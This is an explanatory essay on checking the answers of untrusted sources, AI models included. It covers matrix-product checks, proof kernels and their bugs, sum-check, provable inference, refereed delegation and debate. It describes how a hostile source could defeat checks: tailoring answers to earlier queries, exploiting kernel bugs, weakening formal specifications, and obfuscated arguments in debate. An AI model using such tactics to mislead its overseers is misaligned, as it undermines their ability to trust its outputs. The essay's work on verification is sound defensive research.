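Checking can work even when the source is rarely right. Suppose the source is right 1% of the time and the receiver keeps asking until an answer passes. This takes about a hundred attempts on average, and only about one in 10,000 accepted answers is wrong. A hostile source that never gives a right answer has at most a one in a thousand chance of getting a wrong answer accepted in a thousand attempts. That chance grows with more attempts, so the receiver should set a limit in advance.

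### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. The standard method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the result is a sum of n products. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a much faster way to check the result.

The source returns a matrix C as the claimed product of A and B. The receiver tosses a coin n times to get a random list r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, the two results match, because A(Br) = (AB)r. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n² multiplications, and the receiver never calculates AB.

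Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the source returns 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93). The source's matrix gives (41, 94), so the receiver rejects it. The list (0, 1) also exposes the error, but (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it because they multiply the second column by zero. The wrong matrix therefore passes half the time when r is chosen at random from these four lists.

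Any wrong matrix C passes a round with probability at most one half. Let D = AB − C. Since C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. C can pass only if row i of D, multiplied by r, equals zero. Once every coin except the one for position j has been flipped, the other positions contribute some total s, so the product is s if the last coin gives 0 and s + d if it gives 1. These two numbers differ, so at most one of them is zero, and the last coin produces it with probability one half. The chance that C passes twenty rounds with fresh coins is at most 1 in 1,048,576.

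Each round takes at most 3n² multiplications, so twenty rounds take at most 60n². When n is 10,000, that is 6 billion, compared with a trillion for redoing the whole calculation. When n is below 60, recomputing takes fewer multiplications. The receiver can save more work by choosing each entry of r from a million numbers instead of two. By the same argument, a wrong matrix then passes a single round at most once in a million times, and when n is 10,000 that round takes about 1/3,300 as many multiplications as recomputing.

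Faster ways to multiply matrices narrow the gap between computing a product and checking it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists results that an unreleased OpenAI model produced in 2026, including one that lowers the exponent from the school method's 3 to at most 9/4. When n is 10,000, n to the power 9/4 is only ten times n². Methods of this kind usually have such large constant factors that nobody uses them, but the example shows that the value of a check depends on the best known way to compute the answer without it.

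A source that knew in advance that r would be (1, 0) could falsify the whole second column undetected. Rounding is a more common problem. It makes the two sides differ slightly even when C is right, so the receiver has to allow a tolerance, and errors smaller than the tolerance go undetected.

### Getting right answers from a faulty program

Blum and Kannan's theory of program checking covers tests of this kind. Their checker receives a program, an input and the program's answer, and may also run the program on other inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker must accept the answer. If the answer is wrong, the checker must reject it with high probability. It doesn't have to detect errors on other inputs, which makes the task much easier than proving the whole program correct. The checker must also do less work than solving the problem would take, not counting the time spent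 running the program, so that it can't simply be a second program that solves the same problem.

When a checker finds an error, the receiver still doesn't have a correct answer. In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that for some functions the receiver can still get the right answer from the faulty program.

Their method works for linear functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). One example is multiplying by 7 on a clock with 101 hours, where the numbers start again from 0 after 100. Suppose a program P is right everywhere except at 12, where the answer should be 84. The receiver picks a random number r, asks for P(12 + r) and P(r), and subtracts the second from the first. If r is 40, P(52) is 61 and P(40) is 78. The difference is −17, which is 84 on this clock.

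Each of the two inputs, taken by itself, is equally likely to be any number on the clock. If P is wrong on a share δ of all inputs, each call is therefore wrong with probability δ, and the difference is right with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This holds for every x, including those where P is always wrong. The receiver can repeat the procedure five times with fresh values of r and take the majority answer. If δ is 1%, that answer is wrong at most about once in 13,000 times.

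The receiver can also test whether δ is small, without knowing the right answers, by picking random pairs x and y and checking that P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y). Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that if a program nearly always passes this test, it agrees with some linear function on nearly all inputs. To check whether that function is the right one, the receiver needs to compare only one known value, such as f(1) = 7, with the corrected answer.

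Self-correction works even if someone has rigged the calculator to get one important sum wrong, because the receiver almost never requests that sum directly. But the calculator's answer must depend only on the input. Suppose instead that the source can base its answers on earlier requests and on the fact that the receiver wants f(12). It answers the request for 40 correctly with 78. The next request, for 52, differs from 40 by 12, so the source returns 62 instead of 61, and the receiver gets the wrong answer, 85. If the source does the same with every pair, all five attempts give 85. Sending the two requests in random order doesn't help, because the source can still tell from the difference which is which. Testing the source beforehand doesn't help either, because it can answer the tests correctly and start giving wrong answers afterwards.

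A receiver that controls the computer can restart an unchanged program before every call, so that it keeps no memory of earlier calls. A language model with fixed weights nearly meets this condition if every request starts a new conversation. But few of the questions people ask such models have the necessary structure. A question about a contract, for example, has no known equivalent of adding a random r to the input and subtracting it from the reply.

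### Certificates that anyone can recheck

Certificates work even if the source has a complete memory and full access to the receiver's checking procedure. They also require no secret random choices, so one receiver can pass a certificate on to others, who can check it themselves.

In the club puzzle, where rivals may not share a team, the program can find its certificate while assigning people to teams. It puts Ann on the red team, her rivals Bob and Cat on blue, and then Bob's rival Dan and Cat's rival Eve on red. If Dan and Eve are also rivals, the split fails. The program traces both back to Ann and returns the ring Ann, Bob, Dan, Eve, Cat. Such a ring always has an odd number of members because teams alternate along the traced path. Two people on the same team are therefore an even number of links apart, and the rivalry between them adds one more link.

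Here the certificate saves hardly any time, because the program finds the answer in a single pass through the list of rivalries. But the checker is much simpler than the program. The program has to keep track of everyone's team and the route back to the start, and there can be a bug in any of this. The receiver only has to count the members of the ring and look up each pair of neighbours in the list.

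For harder problems, a certificate can save a lot of work. The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, concerned maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that such a map can always be reversed if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map, is a constant other than zero. In 2026 Anthropic's model Fable helped find a counterexample with three variables, which Tao (2026) writes out in three lines in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The determinant is −2 everywhere, and the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map cannot be reversed because that output could have come from any of the three.

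A student can check the example with pencil and paper, but finding it was harder. For a map of this size, more than 1,300 coefficients in the determinant must be zero, but a typical polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could have found the example by brute force.

### Untrusted provers and small kernels

If the Jacobian conjecture had been true, mathematicians would have needed a proof to show it, because no list of points could have done so. A formal proof is a certificate for any claim that can be stated in exact logic. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The kernel rejects any invalid step, so the person or model that wrote the proof can be careless or dishonest.

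*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes finding a proof as a search through a space of candidates that grows exponentially with the maximum proof length. Checking a candidate is simple by comparison. The checker for the Metamath proof system has only 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, may have the largest gap so far between the time needed to read a proof and the time needed to check it by machine. Levent Alpöge released the proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that nanoda, a kernel written independently of Lean's own, checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. *Lean verification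 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct a day after its release.

Understanding the proof takes longer than checking it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers, written with the help of several AI models. Two days after the release, the draft had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. Mathematicians therefore knew the theorem was true before they could follow the argument.

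Even when checking an answer takes less work than producing it, the check needs suitable equipment. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked the mathematician behind the blog Xena to look at it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recounts that the mathematician's own computer ran out of memory, and that the check succeeded only on a machine Anthropic gave access to, which had 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A receiver that suspected the source of cheating would need to get such a machine from somewhere else. It would also have to isolate the machine, because compiling a Lean file can run code that the source wrote, which could in theory delete the receiver's files.

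### What if the kernel is wrong?

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a simple arithmetical procedure that always seems to end at 1. Two proof checkers, Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda, accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. The Lean team had a fix for the kernel bug ready an hour after receiving the report.

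In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as a reason to keep kernels small. Paulson doubted that independent checkers were worthwhile, knowing of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Soon afterwards, an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity searched Lean's kernel and found several more mistakes, all of which the independent checker nanoda caught, according to de Moura. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the original bug because its developer had copied that part of the design from the official kernel.

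Lean's developers have since added con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it is consistent. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche's method can never accept a proof of a contradiction. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

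The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain a bug. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same method. The two versions use different compilers, so a proof that passes both is unlikely to have passed because of a compiler bug. This approach still depends somewhat on the official kernel, which checked con-leche's proof.

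In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. But AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and a hostile source would need only one that nobody else had noticed. A receiver can reduce this risk by running several checkers, which takes little work compared with writing the proof.

### The right proof of the wrong statement

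Even with a perfect kernel, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended.

Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is worse, because the proof will pass. If someone accidentally adds an assumption that nothing can satisfy, every conclusion follows from it, and Lean's kernel will accept the proof even though the theorem applies to no actual case.

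Reading the statement is therefore part of the work of checking. This part was easy for the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had examined it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has also proved in Lean, is much harder to read because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The mathematician behind Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the important ones. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through, presumably because a mistake in one of them would probably have made the theorem false. This argument is reasonable if the source is honest, but a hostile source could choose its mistakes so that the theorem remained provable.

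On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Only about 45% of the papers came with some code in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs that a computer can check. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

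None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, as Xena notes. Formalizing the affected argument would have exposed the error, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the wrong sign. However, the withdrawals are weak statistical evidence that formal proof improves reliability. All three papers failed because of a single mistake, and about 55% of all the papers had no code, so a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would more likely than not have been in one without code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) add in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 proofs needed repairs, which they regard as normal in research mathematics.

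Lean code also doesn't guarantee that the paper it accompanies is right. Of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, though Xena gives no reason to expect that the comparison would go badly.

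The written argument can also differ from the formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, point out that an AI model translating a proof into Lean may change the argument until it compiles. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof it accompanies. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but the Lean code gives no assurance about the written proof, which mathematicians will read and build on.

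Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text. Experts can still check one short statement carefully, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Demanding proofs for code and designs

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 that people should demand formal proofs from untrusted AI well beyond mathematics. Their plan builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. A model would write a program and a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer would run the program only after checking the proof. They wanted to extend this to physical equipment, so that a machine for making DNA, for example, would not operate without a proof that the product was safe. Their central argument was that even the most intelligent system cannot prove something false, so the receiver would not need to know whether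 the AI was well-intentioned.

The argument holds for the proof but not for the specification. A theorem about the safety of a piece of DNA needs a formal model of what that DNA does in a human body, and no kernel can check the model against real bodies. The verified collision-avoidance software for Amazon's drones had the same weakness on a smaller scale. Even for ordinary software, a specification covers only what its author thought to include. A program proven to sort a list correctly could also send a copy to a stranger, unless the specification forbids it.

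Many requirements are also hard to express in logic. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) gives the example of a rule that forms must display a warning prominently. A designer can judge whether a warning is prominent, but there is probably no mathematical definition to test it against.

As a partial reply, Tegmark and Omohundro suggested starting with properties that people can already specify, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and leaving aside requirements such as not driving humanity extinct. A partial specification can exclude a whole class of failures, even if it leaves others possible. They also wanted humans to keep control of the specification, with AI helping them find gaps.

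In practice, people may not keep that control. Matsakis describes a requirement from an Amazon project that tracks which software libraries large groups of servers depend on. The requirement is simple in concept, but its exact formula involves chains of dependencies and rules against counting anything twice. Matsakis expects programmers to ask an AI agent for such formulas instead of writing them by hand, and would trust an agent to get this one right. That may be sensible if the agent is honest, but a hostile agent would then control the only part of the process that the kernel cannot check.

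Formal proofs of correctness have become more practical since the 2023 proposal. As late as December 2025, *Automation and Validation* described them as too tedious and expensive to be economical unless an AI could write them. Con-leche shows that AI can now write such a proof for a program that people use. The program executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib, so proving it correct did not require making it slow. The case was favourable, however, because the specification was a precise mathematical statement and an expert in the subject closely supervised the work. Breitner had also spent several weeks with Claude on an earlier design before abandoning it as too inefficient.

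For most software, a proof has to be worth the wait. Matsakis points out that agents still need time to find proofs, and that people won't wait for one if a mistake would do them less harm than the delay. For requirements that nobody can formalise, or that are not worth formalising, Matsakis proposes a weaker check. The agent records why it thinks the program meets the requirement, along with the code and tests it relied on. An ordinary program then checks that this record exists and matches the current code, and makes the agent reconsider whenever the code changes. This catches carelessness and leaves a record for later reviewers. It is not a sound check, because no program examines the reasoning, and an agent trying to mislead the receiver could cite real code and draw a false conclusion from it.

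## Can a weak checker catch a stronger source by questioning it?

Many answers have no short certificate. Suppose a source reports the sum of a billion numbers, any one of which the receiver could calculate itself. Checking the obvious certificate, a list of all the numbers, takes as long as calculating the sum. An interactive proof replaces the list with a short exchange of questions and answers. The receiver picks its questions at random, and a source that has given one false answer needs further false answers to support it. The receiver checks the last answer against a value it calculates itself.

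### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published the best-known protocol of this kind in 1992. It checks the sum of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. Take the polynomial

g(x, y) = x²y + 2x + 3y.

Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the right sum is 11. The arithmetic again uses a clock with 101 hours, so every number lies between 0 and 100. With an honest source, the protocol runs like this:

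1. The source claims that the sum is 11. It adds up the values over y only, leaving x open, and sends the result, u(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = x² + 4x + 3.
2. The receiver checks that u(0) + u(1) = 3 + 8 = 11. It then picks a random value for x, say 5, and calculates u(5) = 48. The source now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 48.
3. The source sends v(y) = g(5, y) = 28y + 10.
4. The receiver checks that v(0) + v(1) = 10 + 38 = 48. It picks a random value for y, say 2, and calculates v(2) = 66.
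5. The receiver puts x = 5 and y = 2 into the original polynomial, gets 50 + 10 + 6 = 66, and accepts.

Now suppose the source claims that the sum is 12. It can't send the true u(x), which gives 11, so it sends something like x² + 5x + 3, which gives 3 + 9 = 12. At x = 5 this false polynomial gives 53 instead of 48, so the source has to defend a second false claim. It can send 33y + 10, because 10 + 43 = 53. At y = 2 that gives 76, but the receiver calculates 66 itself, so the receiver rejects the claim.

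A lying source escapes detection only if a false polynomial agrees with the true one at the random value. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, and two different straight lines at no more than one, a fact that Reed–Solomon codes also rely on. A false sum therefore survives with probability at most 2/101 + 1/101, or about 3%. On a clock with two billion hours, the limit is about one in 700 million. The source has to send each polynomial before it learns the random value, or it could choose a false one that matches the true one at that value.

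With two variables, the receiver saves little work, since it evaluates the polynomial once instead of four times. With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the receiver still evaluates the polynomial only once, after 30 short rounds, while the source does all the adding.

### From sums to whole computations

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum used sum-check to delegate many kinds of computation. Their method represents a computation as layers of additions and multiplications. One sum-check turns the source's claim about the output into a claim about a random combination of the values in the layer below, another turns that into a claim about the next layer, and so on down to the input, which the receiver already has.

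The receiver's work grows roughly with the size of the input plus the number of layers, and only slightly with the total number of operations. The layers need a regular structure, because otherwise the receiver would have to read a description as long as the computation itself. The method also saves little when each step depends on the one before, because the computation then has almost as many layers as steps. An ordinary computer can act as the source, whereas earlier interactive proofs often assumed a source with unlimited computing power. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, credits later researchers with reducing the source's work to a fixed multiple of the original computation.

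A live exchange convinces only the receiver that chose the random values. To make a proof that anyone can check later, the source derives each question from a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of everything it has sent so far, so changing a message changes the question that follows it. But a dishonest source can try many messages in private and publish only one whose question happens to let a false claim pass, so the chance of finding such a question must be tiny. Solberg's system keeps it to about one in 10³¹ per round. The guarantee is also weaker than that of plain sum-check, which holds against a source with any amount of computing power, because this version assumes that nobody can find a weakness in the hash function.

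### What it costs to prove that a model ran

These methods suit language models well because the models' work is mostly matrix multiplication. Until recently, though, proofs still took a great deal of computation. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed around 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). A proof took at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program, according to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, February 2025).

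By November 2026 the multiple had fallen below 100. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve, and Solberg's Sable appeared the same month. Both need only one GPU to produce a proof. The figures for FlashProve come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

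| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Length of the request | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Proving speed | 110 tokens per second | 44 tokens per second |
| Proving compared with an ordinary run | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of the proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
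| Time to check on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |

The multiples have different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is cheaper. Anthropic compared FlashProve with standard serving software on eight GPUs, and Solberg compared Sable with a serving program written for the same system. Solberg puts the price of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents.

According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the model's random choices of words. But FlashProve keeps the model's weights secret, while Sable would leak them after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

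Both systems prove the calculation of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, not that of the original, because ordinary model arithmetic rounds in ways that vary between machines. A provider that wants to prove its answers therefore has to serve the whole-number version. In Solberg's test on Qwen2.5-32B, that version's first choice of token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. For two related models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

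A proof that a protocol works also doesn't guarantee that the code implements it correctly. Lean has checked the mathematical proofs behind FlashProve's protocol, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code agree.

Partial checks take much less computation. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the source first commits to every internal value of the run by publishing hashes, which prevent it from changing the values later. The receiver picks a random output of the network and follows a random path back to the input, recomputing each unit from the values that feed into it. This takes the source milliseconds. In their experiments, the test always caught a substitute model that behaved very differently. The test is not guaranteed to catch a small change, or a source that tailors its internal values to the test.

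*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes random checks on the arithmetic a provider uses, which would remove the need for a whole-number version. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Song chose these settings to catch wholesale cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model.

### A certified run can give a false answer

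If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its provider can prove that the model gave that answer. The proof certifies the run but does not show whether the output is true. Song also excludes the truth of anything that outside tools, such as a search engine, returned during the run.

The proof rules out interference between the model and the receiver. Anthropic's examples are a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money and an attacker who alters the text on its way to the user. The proof is most useful when the receiver has a separate reason to rely on a particular model, such as good results in an independent test, and wants to know that the same model is answering now. Consensus sampling fails if a provider misreports its model's probabilities. The same techniques could in principle certify those probabilities, but the receiver would need a proof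 from every model on every attempt.

### Two sources and a referee

A receiver with two sources can avoid most of this work if at least one of them is honest. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum devised this method and called it refereed delegation. Both sources run the same computation. If their results match, the receiver accepts them. If not, the receiver acts as referee and looks for the point where the two runs first differed.

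Suppose the computation has a million steps. Both sources start from the same state (the contents of memory) but end in different states. The receiver asks each for a hash of its state after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the runs diverged in the second half, and if they differ, in the first. The receiver keeps halving the remaining range this way until one step is left, which takes about 20 rounds because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The sources agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it, so the receiver redoes the step and rejects the source that got it wrong.

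A lying source can't avoid being caught by choosing its hashes cleverly. If it reports the honest hash at the halfway point, it has to defend a false step in the second half, and if not, in the first half. It also can't substitute a different state later, because nobody knows how to find two states with the same hash. To redo the last step, the receiver needs only the few values that the step uses, and it can check these against the hash that both sources accepted.

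The method works with any number of sources, by settling their disputes one pair at a time. Only one source needs to be honest, whereas a majority vote needs more honest sources than dishonest ones. But the receiver investigates only when the answers differ. If there are two sources and both give the same wrong answer, because they share a bug or are colluding, the receiver accepts it. If they give different wrong answers, the receiver exposes one and accepts the other.

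### Applying it to machine learning

Verde, the system that Arun and colleagues built, applies refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. A model's state can fill many gigabytes, so hashing it after every step would be slow. Instead, the sources save a limited number of checkpoints. If their final results differ, the receiver compares the hashes of the checkpoints to find the first pair that doesn't match. The sources then rerun the steps between that checkpoint and the previous one, saving checkpoints closer together. With 100 checkpoints per round, three rounds are enough to find one disputed training step in a million.

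A single training step still involves far more arithmetic than the receiver can handle, so the receiver continues the search within the step. The sources send, in a fixed order, a hash for each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The receiver finds the first operation where the sources' hashes differ and redoes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

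In a dispute, each source repeats less than 1.1% of the training if it saved 100 checkpoints, or less than 6% if it saved 20. For a model with eight billion parameters, 100 checkpoints take up a few terabytes of storage, and 20 a few hundred gigabytes.

Making honest sources agree exactly adds more overhead. Computers round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, so two honest runs can differ slightly. The referee would trace the difference to a single operation and wrongly blame an honest source.

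Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library, RepOps, that makes every machine do the additions in the same order. This limits how much work the hardware can do in parallel. On Nvidia's A100, a model with one billion parameters took 58% longer to run with RepOps, and one with eight billion took 98% longer. Two sources running the larger model would together do about four times the work of one ordinary run, which is still much less than a cryptographic proof requires. On the T4, a GPU with less memory, the smaller model took more than three times as long as usual. RepOps was also limited to 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per source, whereas large models usually run at lower precision on many GPUs.

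The slowdown may be avoidable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced the exact rounding of several types of Nvidia GPU in software, without requiring slower settings for the original run. The operator has to record enough about the run's setup, and the software must avoid certain operations whose order is unpredictable.

Refereed delegation also requires a second party that can run the same model. Song points out that if a company keeps its weights secret, no one else can run its model, so its customers have no second party to challenge its results.

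### When no two runs are alike

Rounding causes less trouble than outputs that vary by design. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, the provider may update it, and a search tool may return different pages tomorrow. If the sources can record the random choices and the tools' replies, they can replay them and compare the results exactly. Otherwise the receiver has to decide whether two different texts are close enough.

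In September 2026, Alimoğlu tested such a decision in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*. A source committed to an answer from a language model. A challenger then ran the model again on the same question up to five times, converted all the answers into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and measured how far the committed answer was from each rerun. The challenger accepted the answer if the median distance was at most 0.608, a threshold that had separated honest from mismatched answers well on other questions.

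The table shows how many dishonest answers the challenger rejected. The last column uses a threshold calculated separately for each question from the distances between the five reruns.

| Dishonest answer | Fixed threshold, 1 rerun | Fixed threshold, 5 reruns | Threshold set per question, 5 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from another question | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Confidently false answer to the right question | 3 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
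| False answer chosen to pass the fixed threshold | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| False answer chosen to pass the per-question threshold | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The results depended on the type of attack and hardly changed with extra reruns. More reruns give a better estimate of how far the false answer is from a typical honest one, but don't increase that distance. A typical false answer to the right question was 0.24 from the reruns, well inside the fixed threshold, so the checker still accepts it when the distance is measured more precisely.

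Honest answers were typically 0.088 from the reruns, so a false answer could be much further away and still pass the 0.608 threshold. The per-question threshold removes much of that leeway when the model answers consistently. With five reruns it accepted all 15 honest answers, but with three reruns it rejected three of them. Neither threshold caught an answer that reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles, because that answer was only 0.115 from the honest one. Contradictory texts can get similar numbers, as they can in votes on prose.

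The experiment was small and used one artificial series of tasks, so the detection rates will not carry over to other systems. But the reason the extra reruns failed applies to any fixed measure of similarity that false answers can satisfy.

### Choosing the better of two models

Two competing sources can also help when the disputed facts are expensive to establish. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026; first released in October 2025) considers a researcher who has two models that predict how proteins interact and wants the more accurate one. Checking a single prediction may require making the proteins and examining them under an electron microscope.

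In the simplest version, the researcher draws a random sample of proteins and sends it to two sources, at least one of them honest. For each protein, the sources report what both models predict and what really happens. If the reports match, they are correct. If they differ, the researcher checks one disputed value and then uses only the figures from the source that got it right. The researcher therefore does at most one experiment, although the honest source has to know the result for every protein in the sample.

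A random sample is of little use when the models are almost equally good. If they disagree on one input in a million, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain no disagreement. Canetti and colleagues therefore sample only from the inputs on which the models disagree. The receiver can't find these inputs efficiently by itself, so the sources help to draw the sample, using a protocol that prevents a dishonest source from biasing it.

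With high probability, the chosen model's error rate is then at most 1 + ε times the better model's, for any small ε the receiver chooses. If the better model is wrong on 1% of inputs and ε is 0.1, the chosen one is wrong on at most 1.1%. The sample size is proportional to 1 + 1/ε² and doesn't depend on how rarely the models disagree. With only one source, the receiver would have to know the truth for almost every possible input to do as well.

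Unless the sources already know something useful about the models, the number of queries they have to make to the models grows exponentially with the length of the input. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method with this kind of guarantee can avoid that growth. Their results are theorems, and a practical version would need models with enough known structure to make the search feasible. The simpler version avoids the exponential growth if a small fixed error is acceptable.

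### Debate

Most questions people ask AI models involve arguments in ordinary language, which cannot be checked by rerunning a program. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to question a source about such arguments. Two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Each model tries to show the judge the weakest point in the other's case, so the dispute narrows until the judge can settle it.

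*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program, too long for a person to check. One model writes the change and another reviews it for faults. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the calculation, the reviewer disputes one call to a software library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

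This resembles the search for a single disputed step in refereed delegation. There, an honest source has run the same program, so it knows the correct state at every point and can tell where the other source's run went wrong. But in a debate, a dishonest model chooses how to break its argument into steps, and its honest opponent has no correct version of those steps to compare them with.

Suppose a dishonest model supports a false conclusion with a 100-step argument in which one step is wrong, and neither model can locate the error. The honest model may correctly identify the conclusion as false, which means some step must be wrong, but if it has to name the step, it will be right about 1% of the time. The judge will usually see the honest model challenge a sound step and lose, which is also what would happen if the whole argument were sound. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated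 arguments, in 2020 after it arose in experiments with debate.

A 2024 version of debate avoids the problem by requiring a model to write out its complete argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. For the program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works. The requirement removes much of the efficiency that made debate attractive, because the models can no longer go into detail only where they disagree.

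Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, changes which model has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

In the 100-step example, the estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being true. These figures imply that about one step is wrong, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular figure is mistaken, but it can't locate the wrong step either, so it has no better estimate for any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator using a comparable amount of computing can, on average, defeat a dishonest prover.

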